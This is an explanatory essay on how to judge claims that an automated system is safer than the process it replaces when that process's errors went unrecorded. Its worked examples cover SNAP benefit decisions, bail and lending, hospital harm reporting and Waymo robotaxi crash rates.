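# Claiming that an automated system is safer than the process it replaces when the old errors were never recorded

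## What the claim "safer than the old process" needs in order to be true

A comparative safety claim is a claim that a new system causes less harm than the old process on the same work. The old process may be people, paper forms or an older computer program. Car makers compare automated driving with human drivers, hospitals compare image-reading software with radiologists, and government departments compare automated decisions with those officials used to make. Each comparison needs a rate of error or harm for both the new system and the old process. A developer can usually measure the new system's rate because the system is still there to test, but the old process's rate has to come from records that often nobody kept.

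Suppose a county office hands its decisions on food assistance from caseworkers to software. In the first month, senior staff check 1,000 of the software's decisions by hand, interviewing applicants where necessary, and find 30 wrong, a rate of 3%. The office announces that the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. But nobody ever checked a sample of the caseworkers' decisions, so the office has only appeals and a few managers' impressions to compare against. The old files contain only what caseworkers wrote down, so they can't show what an applicant would have said in answer to a question the caseworker forgot to ask. The caseworkers may have got 12% of their decisions wrong, or only 1%, in which case the announcement is false. The office can't tell which from its records.

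This office is imaginary, and a real one could do better. The officials who run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food, count mistakes. According to the US Department of Agriculture, states re-check a total of 50,000 cases a year, and the department then reviews about half of those again. The reviewers interview households and look for outside evidence of their circumstances. The national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, according to Suzanne Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (*Newsweek*, 2026). Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia therefore have a measured error rate to improve on with the AI tools they have bought, which flag likely mistakes but leave the decisions to caseworkers.

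An error is a decision that differs from the correct one, and harm is the damage that follows. SNAP's error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but, as USDA explains, leaves out any mistake at or below a tolerance threshold. It also leaves out eligible families whom an office wrongly turned away, because reviewers measure those mistakes separately. The rate therefore includes large overpayments that do households little damage but omits wrongful refusals that leave families without grocery money. A state's rate could improve even as the state wrongly refused more families.

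Exposure is the amount of work over which errors are counted, such as miles driven, patients seen or decisions made. The US food assistance program SNAP measures it in dollars of benefits. In an example from FRAC (2026), a backgrounder by the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, a state issues $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 of that to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. USDA adds the three amounts without subtracting underpayments from overpayments, so the error rate is 6%. Counting households instead of dollars could give quite a different rate for the same month.

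Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, known independently of the processes being compared. SNAP's reviewers approximate it by asking the household again. The baseline is the old process's rate of error or harm, used to judge the new system. The comparator is the process or standard of performance chosen for the comparison, such as the average caseworker or a careful one.

### Absolute and comparative claims

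A developer can avoid a comparison with the old process by making an absolute claim, that the new system's rate of harm is below a fixed tolerable limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples of such limits from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and applying that limit doesn't require knowing how dangerous earlier aircraft were. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

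For the county office, an absolute claim might be that the software gets fewer than 5% of decisions wrong. The hand check supports that directly, because it found 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, which puts the true rate between about 2% and 4%. But the office has no authority to cite for the 5% limit. SNAP has something close to a limit, since under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits. Many other kinds of official decision have no comparable limit.

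A comparative claim avoids the need to set a limit on acceptable risk. The argument is that people already accept the old process, so they should accept something that does less harm. European transport regulation has a similar principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the comparative form for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, when nobody can quantify absolute safety but someone can still infer relative safety. Missing records are a particular problem here because people turn to the comparative claim when they lack numbers, yet it requires one more number than the absolute claim, the old process's error rate.

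### The argument in six premises

The comparative argument has six premises, and a missing record weakens every one of them.

1. *The old process errs at rate H.* Without a record, H is a guess or a figure that someone borrowed from another office.
2. *The new system errs at rate N.* Testers who use the caseworkers' old decisions as the answer key will mark the software wrong when it corrects a caseworker's mistake and right when it repeats one.
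3. *Someone counts both in the same way over similar cases.* An appeals drawer holds only the errors that an applicant contested, while a hand check finds most of them, so the two counts have different recording rates (the share of real errors that enter the record).
4. *N is below H.* With H missing, the inequality has only one side.
5. *Being below H is good enough.* Nobody can judge whether the old rate deserves to be the standard without knowing what it was.
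6. *The comparison stays valid after the switch.* Once the caseworkers have left, nobody can go back and measure them on the applicants and rules of a later year.

It is easy to break the requirement of similar cases by accident. Suppose caseworkers used to decide every application and made errors on 2% of the simple ones and 10% of the hard ones. If four in five applications were simple, their overall error rate was 3.6%. The software decides only the simple applications, passes the hard ones to staff, and has an error rate of 3%. That is lower than the caseworkers' overall rate but higher than their 2% on simple applications. To notice this, the office would need a record that separates the two kinds of case, not just a single overall figure.

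N can also be missing. Michigan's SNAP tool, MiCARA, carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, which a state official called "a massive improvement". But Blake noted that the state has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case. Developers can usually fill that gap because the tool is still running. Premise 5 differs from the other five because it is a judgement about what people ought to accept, which no count of errors can settle.

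### Marginal risk

Researchers call the difference between the two levels of risk marginal risk. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a paper from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, define it in effect as

R(new) − R(old)

so a positive result means that the switch adds risk and a negative one means that it removes some. R can be a single error rate. In the CSIRO version it is a list of nine quantities, among them safety, fairness, privacy and cost, and a new system may then come out better on some and worse on others.

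Chen and colleagues argue that evaluators should look at this difference instead of absolute risk, and that they can do so without ground truth. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise holds that marginal risk is in general easier to measure than absolute risk. Arithmetically, this cannot be right, because marginal risk depends on R(old) as well as R(new). The county office knows that R(new) is about 3%. The marginal risk is plus 2 percentage points if R(old) was 1%, and minus 9 if it was 12%. Without measuring R(old), the office can't tell whether the new system raised or lowered the risk.

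Marginal risk can be measured without knowing either process's error rate, though, when both processes decide the same cases. Suppose caseworkers and software each give a yes or a no on the same 1,000 applications and agree on 940. On those 940 they are right or wrong together, so any shared mistakes cancel out of the difference, and experts need to settle only the remaining 60. If the software was wrong on 20 of them and the caseworkers on 40, the marginal risk is (20 − 40)/1,000, or minus 2 percentage points. The method still requires the right answers in those 60 cases and caseworkers who are still deciding applications. An office that makes its claim after the caseworkers have gone has no second set of decisions to compare. Chen and colleagues mostly compare processes on stand-ins for risk, such as how consistent their answers are, which gives a difference in consistency but leaves open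 how well consistency tracks risk.

Without H, nobody can convert a percentage reduction in errors into a number of people spared. A vendor who promises "40% fewer errors" may mean a fall from 5% to 3%, which spares 400 people in every 20,000, or from 0.5% to 0.3%, which spares 40. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point about increases: 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The paper therefore recommends stating changes in risk in absolute terms and defining the baseline clearly.

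### The non-inferiority margin

Samples never give exact rates, so a claim to be "no worse" needs a tolerance. This tolerance, called the non-inferiority margin, is how much worse than the old process a new system may be and still count as no worse. Drug trials use such margins routinely, mostly where it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator, FDA, tells companies to fix the margin in advance and then calculate a 95% confidence interval for how much less effective the new drug is than the established one. The new drug passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. The guidance covers effectiveness and expressly excludes safety, but the same arithmetic applies to error rates.

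Suppose the county office had reached its caseworkers before they left, checked equal numbers of their decisions and the software's, and set a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Decisions checked, each | Caseworkers wrong | Software wrong | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 52 | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.1 | Not shown to be "no worse" |
| 2,000 | 100 | 104 | 0.2 | −1.2 to 1.6 | Counts as "no worse" |
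| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Counts as "no worse", though it is worse |

A sample of 1,000 decisions each is too small to rule out a gap of more than 2 points, but 2,000 each is enough. With 20,000 each, the software makes 200 more mistakes than the caseworkers did, and the whole interval lies above zero. The software is therefore worse beyond reasonable doubt, yet it still passes. The FDA includes an outcome of this kind among its six illustrations. "No worse" here means "worse by less than an agreed margin", so readers of the claim need to know that margin.

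The choice of margin also depends on a record of past performance. The FDA allows a margin no larger than the entire effect of the established drug, which companies estimate from earlier trials, preferably against a placebo. An office that never recorded its caseworkers' errors has no comparable data. It can't tell whether a margin of two percentage points would allow a modest increase in the error rate, from 20% to 22%, or a tripling, from 1% to 3%.

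FDA also warns that a non-inferiority trial depends on the established drug having had its expected effect on these patients, which the trial does not measure. If it had no effect, a new drug could match it without working, so similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". An office has the same problem if it has no record of its caseworkers' errors and reports only how often its software agrees with them. High agreement may mean that both are usually right, or that the software makes the same mistakes as the caseworkers.

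Margins also add up across updates. If each new version of the software is allowed to be 2 percentage points worse than the last, five updates can raise the error rate from 5% to 15% even though each one passes. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" worry of this sort among developers of the most capable AI models. They report that these developers variously measure marginal risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, found that these developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline is a world with modern AI or one without it.

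### Old processes that nobody validated

The CSIRO researchers treat the county office's situation as the normal one. Chen and colleagues observe that people accept an existing process because it has not caused a major failure or because they have no better alternative, and that they have rarely quantified its risks. Lee and colleagues describe many of the human workflows and older systems that AI now replaces as "never rigorously validated". They also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and found that comparative claims frequently rely on a baseline whose own level of safety assurance is left undefined. They interpreted a literature and did not survey workplaces, so they give no figure for how common the gap is. Their finding does suggest that writers of safety arguments often do not address premise 1.

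Chen and colleagues sort the obstacles to ground truth by cause. Some answers are unknowable, such as what a defendant kept in jail would have done on bail. Some come late, as when fraud by an approved supplier surfaces years after the contract. Others take too much work to get, as when three experts would each have to spend five hours reading every paper that a conference receives. The remaining cause is what they call withheld ground truth, where an organisation does not collect or disclose answers that are fairly easy to get, often because it is unwilling to track how accurate or fair its own people are. The county office fits this last cause, since its senior staff could have checked a sample of caseworkers' decisions in any month.

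## Why errors go unrecorded and how the gap distorts the comparison

The county office's errors went unrecorded because it never checked its caseworkers' decisions. Errors go unrecorded for other reasons too, and the reason often determines whether anyone can recover them later. The table lists six reasons, each with an everyday example and the closest of the four kinds of missing ground truth that Chen and colleagues distinguish.

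| Why the error goes unrecorded | Example | Kind of missing truth |
|---|---|---|
| It falls below a reporting threshold | A shop logs till shortages only above $10, so a cashier who gives $5 too much change leaves no trace | Withheld |
| The person who made it has to report it | A nurse gives a tablet to the wrong patient, sees no ill effect and doesn't fill in the form | Withheld |
| Nobody follows the case up | A clinic sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis, and the patient goes to another clinic | Expensive or withheld |
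| The outcome comes years later | A surveyor passes a house whose foundations crack nine years on | Delayed |
| The decision hides the outcome | A bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it | Unknowable |
| The institution prefers not to know | A university never asks a second examiner to re-mark a sample of essays | Withheld |

"Withheld" appears so often because Chen and colleagues use it for records missing through oversight or privacy concerns as well as reluctance. These gaps are usually the easiest to repair. If the university kept last year's essays, it can still ask someone to re-mark them. But the bank can't learn what a refused applicant would have done, however much it spends.

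Errors can go missing from a record at several stages. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) read medical records from October 2018 and found 266 cases of harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals had recorded 94 of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Only 15 of those 94 met federal or state criteria for reporting outside the hospital, partly because most state systems cover a narrow set of events. Hospitals reported 5 of the 15, so an analyst who relied on the mandatory reports would have counted 5 cases instead of 266. Minor road crashes go missing from police records in a similar way.

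Hospitals mostly attribute unreported harm to staff not seeing it as reportable. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, from 2012, estimated that these systems captured 14% of harm events among Medicare patients. Administrators said that staff had not seen another 61% as reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not in these cases. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes the 2025 follow-up, in which staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. These are the hospitals' own explanations, though. Fear of blame is another obvious reason for staff not to report their own mistakes, but administrators have little reason to mention it to a government inspector.

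The number of blood clots a hospital records after surgery depends partly on how often it looks for them. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, compared clot rates at 2,786 US hospitals, using almost a million Medicare discharges. For every 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least ran 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most ran 167 and recorded 13.5. The researchers adjusted for patients' risk, since some hospitals may scan more because their patients have more clots. They also found that hospitals with more accreditations and quality programmes gave preventive treatment slightly more often and still recorded more clots. They concluded that hospitals that look harder for clots find more and so appear worse.

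An institution that looks for errors less often finds fewer of them, which gives it a practical reason not to look. When Bilimoria and colleagues wrote, clot rates were about to affect hospitals' income, and a hospital could lower its recorded rate by scanning less.

### When the decision hides its own outcome

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls such data selectively labelled, because the recorded outcomes result from earlier human choices and don't represent everyone who applied for a loan or appeared in court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention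 Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem arises especially where a decision screens people in or out.

Selective labels are worse than ordinary under-recording because they remove one type of error from the record completely. For example, a lender might get 10,000 applications under each process, and in each case 9,000 of the applicants would repay.

| | Loan officers | Software |
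|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved and later defaulted (on record) | 400 | 100 |
| Refused but would have repaid (hidden) | 1,400 | 4,100 |
| All errors | 1,800 | 4,200 |

The software has more than doubled the lender's errors by refusing thousands of people who would have repaid. The lender's records show a 75% drop because they don't count those refusals as errors. A wrongful refusal may do more or less damage than a bad loan, but the lender can't weigh the two without some idea of how many refusals were wrong.

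Researchers can fill in the hidden outcomes by assumption. If every applicant the loan officers refused would have defaulted, the officers made only the 400 errors on record. If the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same 5% rate as the approved ones, the officers were wrong in 1,900 of the 2,000 refusals, and they made 2,300 errors in total. The files don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every method of filling in such outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

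*The Selective Labels Problem* gets around this with a method it calls contraction, which relies on some judges being stricter than others. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 while a strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900, whose behaviour after release was recorded, and let the algorithm pick the 200 riskiest to detain. That leaves 700 released, the same number as the strict judge, and the researchers can count how many in each group failed to return to court. They don't have to guess what the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have done, because the comparison keeps them in jail.

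Contraction needs only old case files, so it can still work after the old process has ended. But the files have to show who decided each case, and the decision-makers must have differed in strictness while receiving similar cases. Contraction also can't test whether the algorithm would be right to release someone whom even the most lenient judge detained.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared an algorithm with judges' bail decisions, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges along with other methods. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The second figure is indirect evidence about the unrecorded errors, since it implies that judges were detaining many people they could have released safely. Kleinberg et al. also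 warn that judges may have aims the algorithm doesn't predict, such as preventing violent crime specifically or avoiding racial inequity.

A lender that still employs loan officers can also assign each applicant to the officers or the software at random. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary from December 2025, discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials of this kind. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of good borrowers. In the example, the officers approved 7,600 people who repaid and the software approved 4,900, so the software must have refused 2,700 more good borrowers. It also approved 300 fewer people who defaulted, so it made 2,400 more errors overall. The lender can calculate that difference without knowing how many errors either one made, as long as a borrower's chance of repaying doesn't depend on who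 approved the loan.

### The recording-rate formula

In most records the loss is partial. Some errors of each kind get in and others don't, and a simple formula describes the result, provided that every entry is a real error:

recorded rate = true rate × recording rate

Take an old process and a new system that each handle 10,000 similar cases.

| | Old process | New system |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 100 | 60 |
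| Recording rate | 20% | 95% |
| Recorded errors | 20 | 57 |

The new system makes 40% fewer errors than the old process but has almost three times as many recorded errors, 57 against 20. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two recording rates, 95% to 20%, or 4.75. Multiplying the true ratio of errors (0.6) by 4.75 gives the recorded ratio (2.85).

A low recording rate therefore doesn't distort this comparison if it is equally low for both processes. If both recorded 20% of their errors, the records would contain 20 and 12 errors, which is still a 40% improvement. But replacing people with software usually changes how errors are found. Software can store every input and output, so a reviewer can redo any decision. Developers also tend to test a new system much more closely than anyone tested the people it replaces.

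### The break-even recording rate

A developer who knows that the new system makes 60 errors, and that the old process recorded 20, doesn't need the old process's exact error rate to say which is better. It is enough to know whether the old process really made more than 60. The break-even recording rate is the recording rate of the old process at which the two would have equal true error rates. With equal exposure, it is

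break-even recording rate = old process's recorded errors ÷ new system's true errors

which here is 20/60, or 33%. If the old process recorded less than a third of its errors, it made more than 60 and the new system is better. If it recorded more than a third, the new system is worse. In the example it recorded a fifth, so the new system wins.

A claimant can also overcorrect for unrecorded errors. Suppose the old process made 40 errors, of which 20 were recorded. A claimant who assumes that only 10% were recorded estimates that the old process made 200 errors. A new system that makes 60 then appears to make 70% fewer errors than the old process, when it actually makes 50% more.

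The next table varies the assumptions but keeps the same two figures, 20 recorded errors for the old process and 60 actual errors for the new system.

| Assumed recording rate of old process | Implied true errors of old process | New system, with 60 errors, appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 85% better |
| 10% | 200 | 70% better |
| 20% | 100 | 40% better |
| 33% | 60 | Equal |
| 50% | 40 | 50% worse |
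| 100% | 20 | Three times as bad |

Halving the assumed recording rate doubles the estimated number of errors in the old process. Nothing in the calculation limits how low the assumed rate can be, so a claimant who is free to choose it can make almost any system look like an improvement. Stating the break-even rate makes that harder, because readers can see that the claim depends on the old process having left at least two in every three errors unrecorded, and can ask for evidence of that.

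### Recording rates that researchers have measured

Measuring a recording rate requires searching the same cases again by a more thorough method. *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) reports such a search at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The researchers used three methods to look for harm to the same 795 patients, a random sample of adults who had stayed more than 24 hours in October 2004.

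One source was each hospital's voluntary reporting system. Another was a federal agency's Patient Safety Indicators, which a computer calculates from the codes hospitals assign at discharge. The most laborious was the Global Trigger Tool, a structured method for reviewing medical charts. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look through a chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or an order to stop a drug. When they find one, they investigate whether care harmed the patient, and a physician signs off on the result.

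| Method | Harm events found | Share of the 393 events |
|---|---|---|
| Structured chart review | 354 | 90% |
| Discharge-code indicators | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

The counts add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the total includes some events twice. This hardly affects the conclusion, since 4 is about 1% of either 393 or 354. Voluntary reports included none of the eight events in the most severe category, death, while the discharge codes and the chart review picked up four each.

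At one of the hospitals, a separate physician-led team reviewed everything on file about each patient, including earlier health records and financial data. Compared with that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of harmed patients and flagged no unharmed patients. The discharge-code indicators identified 5.8% of harmed patients, and voluntary reporting identified none.

Classen and colleagues had a stake in the result. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, partly funded the study, and all of the researchers were affiliated with the institute in some way. The detailed check at one hospital gives some reassurance, but even there reviewers could find only what someone had written down. Direct observation of care finds more harm than chart review does, so the true recording rates were probably lower. The researchers also counted all physical injury from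 medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not it was preventable, so the recording rate they found may not be the rate for mistakes.

HHS OIG found higher recording rates in its national samples. In 2012 it reported that hospitals had recorded 14% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2008. Its later report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed 49% of harm events among patients discharged ten years later. The inspectors couldn't tell for another 16%, so the recording rate was between 35% and 51%. Part of the rise may come from a wider definition of recording, because the later study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports.

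These estimates fall on both sides of the 33% break-even rate in the worked example. An old process with 20 recorded errors would have made about 143 errors if 14% were recorded, and about 39 if 51% were. The new system's 60 errors would be 58% fewer than the first total or 53% more than the second. A developer who borrows a recording rate from published research can reach either conclusion, depending on which study of the same country's hospitals they choose.

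The two surveys also show how a change in recording can look like a change in safety. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27% of Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018, a small change. Multiplying each figure by its recording rate gives recorded harm of about 4% in 2008 and between 9% and 13% in 2018. The calculation is rough because the harm rates count patients and the recording rates count events. But a hospital that introduced a new computer system between those dates and looked only at its own records could have concluded that the system had more than doubled harm to patients.

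*Crime in England and Wales* (2026), from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), shows police-recorded crime, excluding fraud and computer misuse, rising from 3.6 million offences in the year to March 2015 to 5.2 million in the year to March 2026. The ONS attributes the increase largely to better recording. Its household survey of people's experiences of crime, which doesn't depend on police practice, shows a 14% fall since 2017 in the crimes it covers, including fraud.

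Police records also show how an audit can measure a recording rate. For HMIC's 2014 report *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, inspectors examined more than 8,000 reports of crime and found that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes people told them about, or more than 800,000 a year. Inspectors have continued to check police forces since then. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, they take a sample of incidents and see whether police recorded a crime when they should have.

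An audit of this kind covers only the crimes lost after they are reported. According to the ONS survey, victims reported just 36% of crimes to the police, again leaving out fraud and computer misuse. If police record 81% of the crimes reported to them, the overall recording rate is 0.36 × 0.81, or about 29%. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different years and cover different victims. An office with a good audit of its complaints file could also undercount its errors if it forgot about the people who never complained.

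### When no correction is needed

If the new system's full count of errors is below the number that the old process recorded over the same number of cases, the new system makes fewer errors regardless of how many the old process missed, because unrecorded errors can only add to the old total. Suppose that in 10,000 cases each, the new system makes 8 errors and the old process recorded 20. The break-even recording rate is 20/8, so the old process would have to have recorded 250% of its errors for the two to be equal, which is impossible. This is the strongest simple test for someone with a poor record of the old process, since it requires no estimate of what is missing.

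The test has to allow for chance. A new system with 18 errors would also pass, but two equally good processes could easily differ by two errors in 10,000 cases. The test is also unreliable if the old record contains false entries. If 14 of the 20 recorded errors were unfounded complaints, only 6 were real, which is fewer than the new system's 8.

False entries can make up a large part of a record. Classen and colleagues tested a broader set of discharge codes at one hospital. The codes identified 46.6% of harmed patients but also flagged 9.9% of unharmed ones. If a third of 1,000 patients suffered harm, the codes would flag about 155 patients correctly and 66 wrongly, so about 30% of the entries would be false.

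Differences in definition can also reverse the result. HHS OIG found harm to 25% of patients in the 2018 sample, but to only 13% when it counted just the harm its physicians judged preventable. If a hospital's old record covers all harm and its new system's record covers only preventable harm, the new system will seem to have roughly halved harm even if the actual rate is the same. The cases also have to be similar in difficulty, or a system that handles only simple applications, like the county office's software, can look better than it is.

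The count of the new system's errors must also be complete, and logging every decision doesn't show which ones were wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many important failures of AI systems look plausible enough for users to overlook. They also worry that these systems weaken the human checks that would otherwise have caught the mistakes. Their perspective article doesn't estimate how often this happens. If, for example, a new system makes 120 errors and staff notice 12, its record looks better than the old process's 20. To use the test safely, the office has to check a random sample of the new system's decisions, including the ones nobody complained about.

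## Road crashes: four ways to repair a partial record

Researchers have compared automated cars with human drivers for more than a decade, and their main difficulty is that the two groups report crashes under different rules. US drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than a set amount of damage, typically $1,000. By contrast, California has since 2014 required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report crashes with any damage. In 2021 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order that imposed similar duties nationwide and at first covered almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions one company that reported a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot.

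Many people also don't report crashes when they should. The usual source is *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). They estimated that over half of US crashes were never reported to the police. Some were too minor to need reporting, but about a third of the crashes that injured someone also went unreported.

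These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. Teoh and colleagues studied reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In that period, Waymo's robotaxis drove about 50 million miles in several US cities with no human driver in the car. The driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing those two rates directly would suggest that Waymo's cars crashed 83% more often than people did.

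The break-even recording rate is 4.06 ÷ 7.4, or about 55%. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police files record less than half of crashes, which slightly favours Waymo. However, their figure is national and may leave out the very slight contacts that Waymo had to report.

Researchers have tried four repairs. They add an estimate of crashes that people didn't report, count only crashes too severe to go unrecorded, limit the automated fleet's record to crashes a person would have reported, or replace the police files with another record of human driving.

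### Adding the crashes that people didn't report

Waymo uses this repair for crashes that cause any injury. Its Safety Impact page assumes that police records omit 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. The records would then hold 68% of them, so the correction adds 47 crashes for every 100 on file.

Applying the same method to every crash in the IIHS data requires two recording rates, because people report injury crashes more often than crashes that only damage property. Per million miles, human drivers had about 1.5 police-reported crashes with an injury and 2.55 without. Dividing 1.5 by 0.68, the recording rate for injury crashes, gives 2.2. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing Blincoe and colleagues both times. If 60% go unreported, the 2.55 becomes 6.4 and the human total is 8.6, so Waymo's rate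 of 7.4 is 13% lower. If 69.7% go unreported, the human total is 10.6 and Waymo's rate is 30% lower.

Waymo's record is better either way, but how much better depends on a number that nobody has measured in these cities. The company notes that reporting may differ from place to place and that a confidence interval for the correction would be hard to calculate.

The repair also assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor contacts that a fleet had to report. Blincoe and colleagues drew partly on a national telephone survey, and a driver who remembers a dented door may well forget a touch between bumpers. Waymo's sensors register such touches. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. If the same share of the 372 crashes were this minor, removing those would cut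 Waymo's rate to about 4.4, which is 49% below the human estimate of 8.6. With them included, the rate is 13% below that estimate.

Waymo's researchers ran a test of this kind on an earlier 7.1 million miles and found that about half of their cars' crashes fell below the 1 mph line. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) cites the test as an example of good practice. The checklist, whose initials stand for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, contains fifteen recommendations from a working group that met in Washington in January 2024. Employees of Waymo and of Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, helped write it, alongside academics, insurers and two of the IIHS researchers. It recommends showing results both with and without a correction for unreported crashes and, where doubt remains, using the assumption that makes the automated cars look worse. Waymo's page reports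 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Without the 32% correction, the human baseline falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction shrinks to 74%.

The checklist also warns against mixing units, which can distort a comparison as much as the missing crashes do. Fleet operators count how many of their own vehicles crash, whereas official summaries often count crashes, and a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in the United States in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. The IIHS figures count vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

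Nobody can simply extend the comparison of all crashes to later years, because NHTSA changed its reporting rule in June 2025. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or more than $1,000 of damage. Below that level, they now have to report only crashes that involved a single vehicle or in which their own car struck something. For example, a company must report a gentle bump if its robotaxi hit the car ahead, but not if a car behind hit the robotaxi. Waymo (2025) stopped publishing the comparison, explaining in its release notes that no record of human driving has this lopsided threshold. It also described the human baseline for all crashes as the least trustworthy one available. Because of the new rule, a fleet's reported crashes can fall after June 2025 without any change in how its cars drive.

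### Counting only severe crashes

Airbag deployments are easy to identify, and police usually attend crashes that cause serious injuries. Researchers who count only these crashes assume that the driverless and human records both contain nearly all of them and define them in the same way. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) concentrated on these outcomes and on reported injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

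Waymo has continued the series with the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The crash counts in the next table come from percentages the company publishes, so they are approximate.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
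| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo corrected only the injury baseline for unreported crashes, and its cars' figure of 0.67 is far below even the uncorrected baseline of 2.56. So in all three rows, its cars did better regardless of what share of human crashes the police recorded.

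This argument works only if the fleet's own count is complete. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that it has missed a crash that injured someone or set off an airbag, because its sensors detect collisions and federal rules require it to report them. Cruise was under the same rules, but it did not fully report a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It later entered into a consent order with NHTSA over that failure. Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes also has a gap, because it includes a crash only if a police report confirms the injury. When Waymo can't get the report in time, it lists the severity as unknown. The count is only three crashes, so three more would double it, although six would still be about 90% below the figure for human drivers.

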